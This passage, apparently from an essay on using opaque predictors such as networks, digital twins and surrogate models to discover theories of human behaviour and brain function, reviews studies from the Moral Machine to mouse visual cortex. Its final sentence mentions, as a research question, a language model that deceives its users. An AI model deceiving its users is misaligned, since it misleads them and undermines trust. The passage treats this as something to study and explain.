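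A lookup table works only if the same cases come up many times. When almost every case in an experiment is new, researchers need a network or another learner that can generalise. They cannot be sure that it has found everything predictable, so its accuracy is only a lower bound on what is possible. If somebody in the invented example later trained a network with an error of 0.100, the theory's completeness would drop from 15% to 10%, although neither the theory nor the behaviour had changed. A low completeness score is therefore more informative than a high one. The score of 15% meant that the theory captured at most 15% of what was predictable, apart from sampling error, whereas a score of 95% against a network might just mean that the network was poor.

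### From a score to a list of mistakes

Completeness measures how much a theory misses but doesn't identify what it misses. Researchers can find that out by comparing the theory with the predictor case by case. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes how Kuperwajs and colleagues trained networks on 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million players of the board game 4-in-a-row. By comparing the networks with a model of how people plan their moves, they found systematic failures in the planning model that had not been apparent from the raw data.

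Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, turned this kind of comparison into a procedure:

1. Train an opaque predictor on a large set of people's responses, and check that it predicts held-out responses better than the theory does.
2. Fit the theory to the same data.
3. Find the cases that the predictor gets right and the theory gets wrong.
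4. Look for something these cases have in common.
5. Amend the theory to allow for it, then go back to step 2. Stop when the theory predicts about as well as the predictor.

The "regret" refers to errors that the theory could have avoided. Only step 4 requires insight, and that insight is into the cases rather than the inside of the network.

Psychologists have long improved theories by studying their largest errors, but they usually compare the theory directly with the data. Agrawal and colleagues show why this works badly in very large data sets. Write f for how people tend to respond to a case, g for the theory's prediction, and y for the recorded response, which is f plus random noise. Then

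average of (y − g)² = average of (f − g)² + variance of the noise

A researcher wants to find the cases where f and g are far apart. But among millions of cases, some will have extreme noise by chance, and these will tend to top the list of the theory's errors. Comparing the theory with the predictor instead of with y removes the noise in y but adds the predictor's own errors. This helps if those errors are small compared with the noise, and they usually shrink as the training data grow.

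### The Moral Machine

Agrawal and colleagues tried the procedure on the Moral Machine, a website that asked people whom a self-driving car should kill when it could not avoid killing someone. They used about 15 million decisions in which the car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The groups included children, doctors, criminals, dogs and cats, and in some dilemmas one group was crossing illegally.

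Their starting theory gave each group a value:

value of a group = sum of the values of its members + adjustments for moral principles

One adjustment lowered a group's value if the car had to swerve to save it, and another lowered it if the group's members were crossing illegally. The theory, which had 22 adjustable numbers, predicted that people would be more likely to save a group the greater its value relative to the other's. The opaque predictor, a network with more than 3,000 adjustable numbers, received the same facts about each dilemma.

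The theory predicted 75.6% of people's choices correctly, and the network predicted 76.8%. If coin-tossing is the baseline and the network is the best achievable predictor, the theory made about 96% of the possible improvement over chance. Yet it was badly wrong about some kinds of dilemma.

The theory's predictions differed most from the network's when a person was crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal was crossing legally on the other side. In one dilemma, the theory predicted that 70% of people would let the car kill the person. The network predicted 27%, and the true figure was 30%. The theory went wrong because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally added up to more than the difference in value between a person and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues added a principle that people should come before animals whatever else is true. Another group of disagreements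 led them to add a principle favouring the young over the old. Both contrasts were among six that the website's designers had built into the dilemmas, so the researchers added the other four as well. After three more rounds, the theory matched the network's 76.8%, and every term in it still had a plain meaning.

If Agrawal and colleagues had compared the theory directly with the data, they would have started with a misleading case. The theory's largest error was on a dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 participants appeared to have killed four people to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, no more than about a quarter did so. The network predicted 17% for this dilemma, close to the theory's 12%. Agrawal and colleagues attributed the 99.4% to noise, but chance alone could hardly have produced it with 649 participants, so the records may have been faulty. Either way, the network's prediction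 was more believable than the data. However, a network may also smooth out a genuine exception if it occurs in only one or two cases.

Patterns that people find by searching through errors may be accidents of one data set. Agrawal and colleagues therefore ran three experiments on new participants, having registered their predictions beforehand:

- People saved criminals from the car less often than other humans when the alternative was a dog, by between 11% and 28%. All 18 comparisons were statistically significant.
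- People were lenient towards children who crossed illegally by themselves, but less so if an adult was with them. Three of the four differences that the researchers predicted were significant, as was one of eight that they had expected not to be.
- When there was no crossing signal, people gave the benefit of the doubt to a woman or an athlete in the car's path, but much less to a man or a large person. All eight comparisons came out as predicted.

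Psychologists therefore learned things about moral judgement from a network whose inner workings nobody had examined. But the network did not explain the findings. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children because children may not know they are doing wrong, an idea from criminal law. They conjecture that the finding about the missing signal reflects motivated reasoning, in which people who want to save someone find reasons to think that person innocent. The experiments confirmed that people make these distinctions but did not test either explanation.

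### Centaur as the predictor

The Moral Machine supplied millions of decisions for training a network, but most psychology experiments are far too small for that. Binz and colleagues suggested using Centaur as a ready-made predictor and tried it on an experiment with only 73 participants. In each trial, participants decided which of two products was better. They knew whether each of four experts approved of each product and how reliable the experts were, from 90% for the best to 60% for the worst.

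The researchers first asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the participants' choices. One of its suggestions was that people pick the product with more approvals, and follow the best expert if there is a tie. Binz and colleagues turned this into a formal model and scored it with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a measure of misfit on which lower is better:

AIC = 2 × number of fitted parameters − 2 × ln(probability the model gave to people's actual choices)

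The suggested rule scored 181.7, which was better than three standard accounts of such choices but far worse than Centaur's 72.5. The researchers then looked at the ten choices on which Centaur did best relative to the rule. In these, people had picked the product with fewer approvals because a better expert had approved it. So instead of using the best expert only to break ties, the researchers blended the two strategies. Each expert's approval now counted for

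weight = s × (1, ½, ¼ or ⅛) + (1 − s) × 1

where the fractions run from the best expert to the worst, and s can differ between people. If s is 0, the person just counts approvals. If s is 1, the best expert outweighs the other three combined. With s at 0.8, the weights are 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, so the best expert outweighs the two worst together (0.7) but not all three of the others (1.3). The blended model scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur, and anyone can work through it with a pencil.

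Centaur had already been trained on data from this experiment, which the supplement to Binz and colleagues' paper lists as part of Psych-101, Centaur's training data. According to the preprint, *Centaur*, this analysis used only the 10% of participants held out of training. Centaur had therefore been trained on the choices of about 66 people doing the same task, though not on those of the seven or so people whose choices it had to predict. Binz and colleagues are right that they did not need to collect new data, but the result does not show that Centaur could guide research on an experiment missing from its training data, which is where a ready-made predictor would be most useful.

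The improvement from 181.7 to 71.7 also needs to be tested on new participants, because Binz and colleagues found the pattern in the choices of the held-out participants and then scored the blended model on the same people. The model had only one extra adjustable number per person, which left little room to fit chance patterns, and AIC penalises each added number. Still, the Moral Machine researchers checked their patterns on new people, which Binz and colleagues did not do.

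Binz and colleagues concluded that people combine two simple strategies and do not follow a weighted-additive strategy, which weights each expert's rating and adds up the results. But their model, which blends the two strategies, is itself a weighted sum of the ratings. It beat a weighted-additive model with fixed weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so the comparison counts against those particular weights. Someone who mixes two strategies and someone who trusts the best expert much more than the rest could make the same choices. Centaur helped the researchers find where the earlier rule failed, but they could not use it to tell which kind of person they were studying.

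### Automating the search

Step 4 of the procedure still depended on a person finding a pattern in a list of cases. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) used a language model, Qwen3-32B, for this step. They gave it the code of a simple model of the product choices, along with the choices that Centaur predicted noticeably better, and asked it to rewrite the code to predict those choices better. A program then refitted the new model and made a new list. The researchers ran the search ten times from each of three standard strategies, stopping after five rounds.

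The final models had an average AIC of 80.72, and the best reached 71.73. Many of them gave extra weight to the best expert, much as the researchers' own blend did. This shows that a language model can find the patterns in a problem where people had already found a good answer. It is less clear how well the method would work on a harder problem, and the researchers call it a proof of concept.

The best model's score was also slightly better than Centaur's 72.5, so Centaur had not reached the limit of what could be predicted. Once a theory predicts as well as the black-box model, the procedure offers little further guidance, even if much remains to be found. Researchers would need a better predictor to continue.

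### Choosing between gambles

*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) applied these ideas to how people choose between gambles, one of the oldest problems in psychology and economics. Its data set covers choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, over 30 times as many as the largest earlier data set.

They did not begin with a single unconstrained network. Prospect theory in its basic form values a gamble as

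value = u(x₁) × w(p₁) + u(x₂) × w(p₂) + …

where each x is a possible payoff and p its probability. The function u gives the payoff's subjective value, and w gives the weight people attach to the probability. Economists normally choose formulas for u and w by hand. Peterson and colleagues let small networks learn the best curves, while keeping the rest of the equation. They then relaxed the theory's assumptions in stages, ending with a network that could use all the information about both gambles in any way at all.

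| Model | Problems on which it predicted the more popular choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with a learned u | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory with learned u and w | 82.33% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.81% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |

This design makes the comparison informative even though the unconstrained network is opaque. If a model predicts better once an assumption is removed, the assumption was probably wrong. The largest improvement came when Peterson and colleagues dropped the assumption that people value each gamble separately. How much people value one gamble apparently depends on what the other offers.

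The researchers next compared the unconstrained network with older theory to see which problems accounted for the difference. The biggest gaps were in choices between a gamble with likely losses and a very uncertain one, and in choices with a dominated gamble, whose every outcome is worse than every outcome of the alternative. They used these findings to build the mixture of theories, the last model in the table. It has two curves for the value of money and two for probabilities, and blends them according to the gambles on offer. For dominated gambles, it doesn't use the curves and instead predicts that a fixed share of people will choose the worse option. The curves are easy to read, and one shows the familiar tendency to mind losses more than equal gains. But two small networks control the blending, so the model is only partly transparent.

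Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, questioned how far these results apply beyond the people who supplied the data. Peterson and colleagues' participants had made their choices online, through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Thomas and colleagues compared these choices with those of 446 people in Israeli laboratories. They trained networks of the same design on each data set and tested them on both:

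| Training data | Error on held-out laboratory problems | Error on held-out online problems |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| Online | 1.38 | 1.00 |
| Laboratory, with simulated guessing and noise added | 1.43 | 1.53 |

The errors are average squared errors multiplied by 100. Each network did well on new problems from its own source and much worse on problems from the other. The two groups of people had behaved differently, and each network had learned patterns specific to its own group. Ordinary overfitting cannot explain the gap, since all the scores come from held-out data.

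Thomas and colleagues looked for the source of the discrepancy between the data sets by examining which features of a gamble made the two networks disagree. The most important features concerned how clearly one gamble was better than the other. When one was clearly better, online participants' choices were closer to an even split than those of laboratory participants. Thomas and colleagues suspected that some people online were guessing and that others chose less carefully than people in a laboratory. If 95% of attentive people choose the better gamble and a fifth of participants guess, the overall share who choose it is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50%, or 86%. When Thomas and colleagues added guessing and noise of this sort to the laboratory network's predictions, its error on the online problems fell from 2.77 to 1.53. They estimate that noise accounts for more than half of the discrepancy.

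This casts some doubt on the mixture of theories, because its special rule for dominated gambles covers the kind of problem where guessing would have the greatest effect. A fixed share of people might choose the worse option because some participants did not read the question, or because attentive people sometimes misjudge such gambles. The unconstrained network correctly showed that older theories fail on these problems in the online data, but its accuracy is the same under either explanation. Psychologists could learn more by giving identical dominated gambles to people online and in a laboratory, and checking whether they were paying attention.

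## Experimenting on the model and taking it apart

In the work on moral dilemmas and gambles, researchers compared a network's predictions with a theory's on cases that people had already faced. They can also test a network on cases that nobody has faced, or study its internal parts. Premise 2 of the duplication argument holds that the fitted model is opaque to researchers in the same way as the target system, which suggests that these methods will not help much.

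Researchers can record and alter a network far more freely than a brain, and they can test it on far more images than they could show an animal. In *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025) showed mice up to 52,868 images at 7.5 images a second, which takes about two hours. Another group recently tried 1.2 million images on a model of monkey neurons. Showing them all once to a living animal at the same rate would take more than 44 hours.

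However, an experiment on a network directly shows only what the network does. To learn about a brain from it, researchers need reason to think the brain would do the same, and the best evidence usually comes from testing the brain.

### From the model to the animal and back

Neuroscientists have a standard way of combining the two kinds of experiment:

1. Record how an animal's neurons respond to many images, and train a digital twin on the recordings.
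2. Search the twin for the image that should make a particular neuron respond most.
3. Show that image to the animal while recording from the same neuron.
4. Compare the neuron's response with the prediction and with its responses to other images. If the prediction was wrong, add the new recordings to the training data and repeat.

The search in step 2 often starts with an image of random noise. A program calculates whether brightening each pixel slightly would raise or lower the predicted response, then changes all the pixels a little to raise it. After many rounds, a pattern emerges. Training a network involves the same kind of calculation, but the program changes the weights instead of the images. Nobody can do this kind of search on a brain, because nobody can calculate how a neuron's response depends on each pixel.

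Step 3 is a demanding test. Any twin overestimates the neuron's response to some images and underestimates it for others, and a search for the highest prediction will tend to find images that it overestimates. Storrs and Kriegeskorte note that changes to a photograph too small for people to see can make an object-recognition network badly misclassify it. If a twin had weaknesses like this, the search would probably find them, and the real neuron would hardly respond to the chosen image. A strong response is therefore good evidence that the twin is right about what the neuron prefers.

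In 2019, Edgar Walker and colleagues showed mice the images that the search produced, and the mice's V1 neurons responded more strongly to them than to control images. Neuroscientists had usually described these neurons as stripe detectors, but many of the images had more complicated shapes. Walker and colleagues learned something new about V1 without having to know how their network made its predictions. Wang and colleagues call experiments of this kind inception loops.

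### What the twins' predictions were checked against

Wang and colleagues checked their model of the mouse visual cortex against living mice, using standard test patterns rather than searching for new ones. Neuroscientists often describe a visual neuron by the orientation, direction of movement and location it prefers. Wang and colleagues fitted a model, or twin, to each of three new mice watching natural videos. They then showed the mice and their twins moving noise patterns and flashing dots, and compared about 30,000 neurons. For the 11% of neurons that were most selective for orientation in the twin, the preferred orientation typically differed between twin and mouse by 4 degrees. With a looser criterion, which 43% of the neurons met, the typical difference was 7 degrees. Random guesses would be off by about 45 degrees.

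These results are impressive because the twins had never been trained on such patterns. Wang and colleagues suggest that laboratories could measure these preferences in a twin and save the animal's time for other experiments. The case is weaker for preferred location, because most neurons were not strongly selective when tested with the dots. For the neurons that were strongly selective in the twin, the preferred locations in twin and animal matched to within about 2 degrees of the visual field.

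Researchers can also keep experimenting on a twin after the tissue it was fitted to has been destroyed. In the MICrONS project, researchers recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one mouse, then sliced that part of its brain and imaged the cells' shapes and connections with an electron microscope. Wang and colleagues fitted their twin to those recordings.

They also used this twin to test whether the model's weights reflected anything about the neurons besides their responses. For each neuron, the model has 512 weights that determine how it combines the features extracted from the video. From these weights, a simple classifier identified which of four visual areas a neuron was in with 68% accuracy (25% for guessing), and which of 11 anatomical types it was with 32% accuracy (9% for guessing). The types lie at different depths, and recording quality also varies with depth, so the classifier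 might have been detecting only depth. But the weights still improved predictions when the classifier also had the neuron's depth. The model had no anatomical data, so the fit had captured differences between neurons that correspond to physical ones. This helps link a neuron's shape to what it does, but it does not show how the neurons work together to produce their responses.

In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) used twins to describe monkey neurons in words. They studied 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4, a later visual area. For each neuron, the twin predicted the responses to 1.2 million photographs. The language model Gemini 3.0 Pro then read detailed captions of the 15 photographs with the highest predicted responses and summarised what those photographs had in common. For one V4 neuron, they shared a prominent eye-like feature with strong contrast.

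To test a summary, the researchers had an image generator draw new pictures from it, then rotated, resized and shifted each picture to find the version with the highest predicted response. For 96.1% of the neurons in each area, the best picture had a higher predicted response than 95% of natural photographs. When the researchers adjusted random photographs in the same way, fewer than 9% of the neurons reached that level. They also wrote summaries of what silences a neuron. These worked for 97.6% of the V4 neurons tested but only 56.6% of the V1 neurons, perhaps because the exact angle and spacing of stripes are hard to put into words.

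No monkey saw the new pictures. Lad and colleagues used the twin both to select the photographs on which each summary was based and to test the pictures drawn from that summary. If the twin mispredicts what a neuron prefers, the summary will repeat the error and still pass the test. Lad and colleagues call tests on animals an essential next step. They are fairly confident of the results because another group has validated similar twins in animals, and because they kept only neurons that the twins predicted well. That excluded nearly half of the recorded V4 neurons, whose preferences may be the hardest to describe.

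The summaries mostly matched what neuroscientists already knew, such as that V1 neurons prefer edges at particular angles. Lad and colleagues see this as evidence for the method because they had not built that knowledge in, though Gemini's training data presumably included it. If the summaries are confirmed in monkeys, they will show that many neurons' preferences can be described briefly even when the model that predicts them cannot. Describing what a neuron prefers does not explain how the circuit produces that preference.

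d'Ascoli and colleagues tested TRIBE v2, their model of human fMRI responses, by repeating well-known experiments on it. They used a public collection of scans of volunteers doing standard tasks, none of which had been in the model's training data. In one experiment, the volunteers had seen pictures of faces, places, bodies and written characters. The researchers fed TRIBE v2 the same kinds of pictures, flashed for one second every eight seconds, and analysed its predicted activity as if it had come from a scanner. The resulting maps highlighted the areas known to respond to each category. In language experiments, the model correctly predicted that sentences would produce a more left-sided response than lists of words, and that sentences about emotional pain would activate different regions from sentences about physical pain.

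The researchers compared these predictions only with existing brain scans, and did not scan anyone to test a prediction whose answer was unknown. Recovering famous results is a sensible first check, but TRIBE v2 fails to recover at least one, the map of visual position that Strawa looked for. If the model predicted an effect nobody had looked for, researchers would have to scan people to find out whether it was real.

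TRIBE v2 may still help researchers decide which experiments to run. A single person's scan is noisy. For the best of the data sets, the model's prediction had about twice the correlation with the group's average response that a typical participant's scan had. A laboratory could try several films on the model, then scan people only as they watch the most promising one.

### Equally accurate twins can differ inside

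The researchers had mostly used the twin as a stand-in for the animal and recorded its outputs. Some researchers have hoped to learn more by studying its internal activity, all of which they can record. This works only if that activity resembles the brain's, or at least does not depend on arbitrary details of the twin's design.

Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, tested how much the design matters. They trained eight twins on the same V1 recordings from three mice running freely in an arena. The twins differed only in the part that processes the images. The researchers then froze each twin and trained a simple linear readout to extract information from its internal activity, such as which of eight orientations a pattern of stripes had. Two of the twins compare as follows:

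| | Twin with an earlier convolutional design | Twin with a SqueezeNet design |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with recorded responses | 0.527 | 0.533 |
| Score for detecting a faint target | 0.908 | 0.906 |
| Accuracy in identifying orientation | 77.6% | 61.4% |

Guessing would give the right orientation 12.5% of the time. The twins predicted the neurons almost equally well, but orientation was much easier to read from one than from the other. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because each figure is an average over three training runs, and the SqueezeNet runs varied a good deal.

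Across the eight designs, information about orientation and faint targets tended to be easier to read out from twins that predicted the neurons better (correlations of 0.79 and 0.88). But a neuroscientist could get different answers about how easily orientation can be read out from V1 by using two twins that predicted equally well. The obvious precaution is to examine several twins and trust only what they share, as with networks trained to switch between rhythms.

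In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) compared the internal stages of Wang and colleagues' model with recordings from a mouse's retina and V1. They showed the model stripes and other patterns drifting in eight directions. In the mouse, retinal activity already differs clearly between patterns. The model's first layers mixed the patterns together, and clear differences appeared only in a later, recurrent stage. The early layers also contained a group of units that responded strongly to every pattern moving in any direction, unlike anything in the retina.

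The recurrent stage was most like V1, averaging 0.53 on four standard similarity measures. The model's output scored only 0.48, even though Wang and colleagues had trained it to match the neurons. Just before the output, the model's units fell into separate groups with nearly identical responses within each group, whereas responses in V1 vary smoothly from one neuron to the next. The model then produced realistic variety by blending these groups. Bertram and colleagues conclude that the model processes stimuli differently from the mouse and is only a "partial digital twin".

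Nobody trained the early layers to behave like a retina, so this result should not be surprising. It also does not undermine Wang and colleagues' experiments checking the model's outputs against mice. But it matters if someone wants to remove part of the model to infer the effect of damaging the corresponding part of the mouse, because there may be no corresponding part. The programs that reproduced the simulated zebrafish's activity without its wiring had the same problem. Bertram and colleagues studied only one model with a limited set of patterns, but they could identify where it went wrong. They suggest adding recurrent connections to the early layers, where the retina has them, and limiting the number of separate groups near the output.

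### Opening a network that sees depth

A network's internal workings can help explain the brain only if researchers work out what its parts do and then find evidence that a brain does something similar. *"What Not" Detectors Help the Brain See in Depth* (Goncalves and Welchman, 2017) completes the first step and part of the second.

A person's eyes see slightly different images, and the brain uses the shift between them, called disparity, to judge depth. According to the usual account, it does this by matching features in one eye's image to features in the other's and rejecting false matches, in which two features look alike but come from different objects. But many neurons in V1 respond best when the two eyes see different patterns, which a single object would not normally produce, and this account doesn't explain what those neurons are for.

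Goncalves and Welchman trained a small network to judge whether patches of natural scenes were near or far. It had 28 filters, each taking input from both eyes' images, and one output unit each for near and far. After training on 32,300 pairs of images, it classified 99% of new pairs correctly. Unlike a digital twin, it was not fitted to brain recordings. But training had set its 21,254 parameters, and at first nobody knew how it did the task.

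The network behaved like V1 when tested with dot patterns in which each dark dot in one eye's image lines up with a bright dot in the other's. These reversed patterns flip and weaken the depth preferences of V1 neurons, and the network's preferences changed in the same way. The network judged ordinary patterns almost perfectly but was right about only 8.8% of the reversed ones. Guessing would have been right half the time, so the network was consistently mistaking near for far.

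To find out why, Goncalves and Welchman sorted the filters by the weights that connected them to an output unit. A filter with a positive weight excites the output, and one with a negative weight suppresses it. Reversed dots hardly changed the activity of the exciting filters but greatly increased that of the suppressing ones. The network was therefore using mismatches as evidence against a particular depth, as well as matches as evidence for it.

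They tested this idea by removing filters from the network. Seven of the filters came closest to detecting the same feature in both eyes, which on the usual account should make them the most important. Removing all seven had no effect on accuracy with ordinary dots, whereas removing seven at random usually reduced it considerably. The researchers also searched for the image that would most excite each output, and found an edge shifted sideways between the two eyes, as a real object would produce. Most of the filters feeding these outputs, however, responded best to patterns that no single object would produce.

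Finally, they noticed that the weights followed a rule, which let them replace the network with one equation:

log L(δ) = r₁c₁(δ) + r₂c₂(δ) + r₃c₃(δ) + …

Here L(δ) is the likelihood that the disparity is δ, and each r is the activity of one filter. Each c(δ) measures how well the filter's left-eye pattern matches its right-eye pattern when one is shifted by δ. It is positive if they match and negative if light parts of one fall on dark parts of the other, so the same filter can provide evidence for one depth and against another. Suppose a filter has c = 0.8 for a shift of two pixels and −0.6 for a shift of four. If its activity is 10, it adds 8 to the evidence for two pixels and subtracts 6 from the evidence for four.

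Storrs and Kriegeskorte present this work as an example of how to get from a network to a concise mathematical description. At least for a network this small that does one task, the work answers Chirimuuta's worry that a network would stay unintelligible even if someone wrote out all its equations. It also suggests that the puzzling V1 neurons may help to rule out depths.

The equation accounts for results that the usual theory does not. For example, people judge depth better in a mixture of dark and bright dots than in dots of only one kind, and the network showed a similar advantage. With a mixture, a wrong alignment often puts dark dots on bright ones, which is evidence against that alignment. Goncalves and Welchman also made the new prediction that reversed dots should interfere most with seeing ordinary dots at the same disparity.

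*A spiking neural network model of 3D perception* describes an earlier proposal that suppression weakens V1's response to false matches. Recordings from monkeys then supported this proposal. Goncalves and Welchman added a reason for the suppression and a formula for how strong it should be.

Later evidence from people is less clear. *Correlated and Anticorrelated Binocular Disparity Modulate GABA+ and Glutamate/Glutamine Concentrations* (2025) reports measurements of chemicals linked to inhibition and excitation while people viewed correct and false matches. False matches went with less inhibition and more excitation in the ventral visual cortex, a later stage of processing, whereas a simple reading of the theory predicts more inhibition. This result does not refute the theory, because the measurements average over a large volume of tissue and the theory concerns specific connections in V1.

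### Smaller networks and simulated choices

In 2019 Hidenori Tanaka and colleagues took apart networks trained to predict the retina's responses. For each of several known retinal effects, they reduced the network to the few units that mattered most and worked out how those units produced the effect. Most of the mechanisms they found agreed with what physiologists already believed, and one was a new, testable hypothesis.

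Another approach is to make the network so small that researchers can inspect nearly all of its workings. Ji-An and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, fitted networks with one to four units to the choices of animals and people in six tasks in which they learned from rewards. The tiny networks predicted individuals' choices better than the standard psychological models did. A one-unit network stores all its information about the past in a single number, so a researcher can graph how each choice and reward changes that number.

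These graphs are easy to compare with existing theories. A standard model of learning updates the value of an option by

new value = old value + a × (reward − old value)

where a is the learning rate. If the rate is 0.2 and the reward is 1, an option valued at 0 gains 0.2 and one valued at 0.5 gains 0.1. Plotting the gain against the old value gives a straight line. Ji-An and colleagues found that learning rates varied with the current state, which would bend the line. They also found that a reward could sometimes make an individual more indifferent between the options. Psychologists can look for both effects in new experiments.

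One person usually makes too few choices to train even a tiny network on that person's data alone. Ji-An and colleagues therefore used knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns from the predictions of another network trained on many participants. With this method, a few hundred choices per person were enough. An opaque network can therefore help produce a transparent one. The tiny networks also show that an accurate model need not be hard to understand, although these tasks are much simpler than recognising objects.

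Fintz, Osadchy and Hertz (2022), in *Using deep learning to predict human decisions*, learned from a larger network by comparing its accuracy with that of two other models, without examining its internals. Their data came from 965 people who chose among four doors 150 times, while the reward behind each door slowly changed. They trained a recurrent network to predict each choice from the previous four choices and rewards, and it was right 72.3% of the time for people it had not been trained on. A standard learning model, which assumes that people try to maximise rewards, was right 68.2% of the time. A third model, which was given only the previous choices and not the rewards, was right 69.9% of the time.

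The researchers then simulated experiments in which the second and third models made different predictions, to see which one the network's predictions matched. When one door was clearly the best, the network predicted that people would choose it, as the learning model did. When no door stood out, the network often predicted that people would continue a pattern, such as trying one door after another. This suggests that people explore partly by habit, not only by calculating which door might give a reward. But the participants received no extra money for doing well, which may have made them more likely to fall into patterns. Someone could test this by repeating the experiment with real payments and comparing how often people follow a pattern when the doors are about equally good.

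### Neuroscience on a microchip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether complete access to a system is enough to work out how it functions. They used the MOS 6502, a chip found in early home computers such as the Apple I. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed all its wiring, so all 3,510 of its transistors could be simulated. Jonas and Kording ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* on the simulation, treated these video games as the chip's behaviour, and analysed the chip with methods that neuroscientists use on brains.

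The chip was a good test because engineers already understand it. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends numbers to a unit that does arithmetic, and stores the results. Engineers can explain how its parts are built from logic gates, and how each gate is built from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording could therefore judge whether the methods had produced anything like the right answer.

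They first analysed the chip's wiring with an algorithm designed to find types of cell in brain wiring, which sorted the transistors into several types. The transistors in some groups shared a role, such as storing information, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the grouping fell far short of explaining how the chip works.

Next, they disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any one of another 1,565 had no effect. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. These 385 transistors do simple jobs, such as adding digits, that one game needs and another does not, but a neuroscientist who found the same result in a brain might conclude that certain cells were specialised for *Donkey Kong*. Other methods, including measures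 of how individual transistors and whole regions behave over time, also found patterns in the data without revealing how the chip processes information.

*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) had made the same point with an imaginary example. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that all those without a working display have a damaged video card. The neuropsychologist now knows that the display needs the video card, but not how the card produces the display.

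The microchip is strong evidence that complete access is not enough. Jonas and Kording had a perfect working copy, knew every connection and could repeat any experiment, but the standard methods did not produce an explanation. The chip is not too complicated to understand, since students learn how such chips work. But it is weak evidence about whether better experiments would succeed. Jonas and Kording point out that they would have learned more from disabling transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one kind of sum. The chip was running games instead, and a game uses nearly all of its parts at once.

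This may be why Goncalves and Welchman learned more from their network. It did only one task, and they had a theory of that task to compare it with. They removed particular filters to test whether matching features were as important as the theory implied, whereas Jonas and Kording removed every transistor in turn without a hypothesis about any of them.

Lindsay proposes using artificial networks to test which neuroscience methods work. A researcher would apply a method to a trained network, use the results to form a hypothesis about how the network does its task, and test it with an experiment on the network. If one kind of method keeps producing hypotheses that fail, neuroscientists should stop relying on it.

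Lindsay thinks networks are better than microchips for testing methods of analysis because they are more like brains, with the work spread across many units. Nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, so there is no correct answer to check against, but Lindsay considers this an advantage. People who know the answer may unknowingly steer an analysis towards it, and methods tested only on systems with simple, familiar mechanisms may be unable to find any other kind.

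Some methods have already done badly in tests like these. Neuroscientists have long paid special attention to neurons that respond to one particular thing, assuming that these neurons matter most for the task. Several studies of artificial networks have found that this selectivity matters much less to performance than they assumed, and that strong selectivity sometimes goes with worse performance. Another study found that a popular way of comparing two systems' activity was sensitive to features unrelated to how the systems did the task. Analysing how the activity changed over time gave more consistent results.

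Complete access to a network also removes some common excuses for failing to explain it. When neuroscientists cannot explain an animal's neural activity, they can blame an unrecorded brain region or a change in the animal's alertness. With a network, they have all the data, so if they still cannot explain it, either their methods are inadequate or no simple explanation exists. Lindsay says that if many good methods failed on many networks, neuroscientists would have reason to doubt that a simple explanation exists for brains as well. A method that succeeded on networks would be useful even if brains work differently, because neuroscientists could use it to discover the difference.

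## When the system to be explained is an AI model

An AI company can read every weight in its own language model, run the model on any input, and change any part of it, whereas neuroscientists study models of the brain partly because they lack this access to the brain itself. A second model of the language model's behaviour is therefore worth having only if it offers something the company cannot easily get from the original, such as a simpler description or answers in plain English. Outsiders may have to rely on a second model because they cannot inspect the original. For example, courts in the United States use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Doboszewski and Elder point out that COMPAS is a black box because its makers keep it secret, and that its documentation suggests it is simple enough to understand.

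### Surrogate models

A surrogate is a model trained on another model's outputs to give the same answers. Suppose a bank uses a large network to approve or refuse loans. An auditor runs the network on 10,000 applications and fits a short list of rules to its decisions. The rules then match the network's decisions on 900 of 1,000 new applications, so the surrogate's agreement with the network, often called fidelity, is 90%.

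A rule that agrees with a network's decisions 90% of the time may explain little about them. If the network approves 90% of applicants, a rule that approves everyone will agree with it that often, but it does not help explain why the network refuses anyone.

Rudin's more basic objection, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), is that an explanation that agrees with the original model in 90% of cases is wrong about it in the other 10%. A refused applicant cannot tell whether their case is in that 10%. If the surrogate always agreed with the network, the bank could use the surrogate instead. Rudin concludes that people making serious decisions, for example in medicine or criminal justice, should use models that are readable from the start.

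The point about discarding the network applies only to readable surrogates. If the auditor's surrogate were another large network, the bank would have two networks that nobody understood, even if their outputs agreed perfectly. The duplication argument applies most clearly here, because everything the surrogate holds about the target came from the target's outputs, and the bank could have consulted the target anyway. An opaque surrogate might still need less computing power to run, or give outsiders something to experiment on, but it would not explain anything until somebody had worked out how it operates.

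Defenders of readable surrogates can reply that an auditor can find out where the disagreements are by running the bank's network as often as necessary. Suppose two thirds of the applications are for small loans, and the rules match the network on 98% of those but on only 74% of the large ones. Overall agreement is still 90%, but the auditor now knows that the rules are a good guide to the network's decisions on small loans and a poor guide to its decisions on large ones.

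Rudin also assumes that people can choose another model, as a bank usually can. But a researcher who wants to know why an existing language model deceives its users cannot find out by building one that is easier to understand, and nobody has a short list of rules that does what a large language model does.

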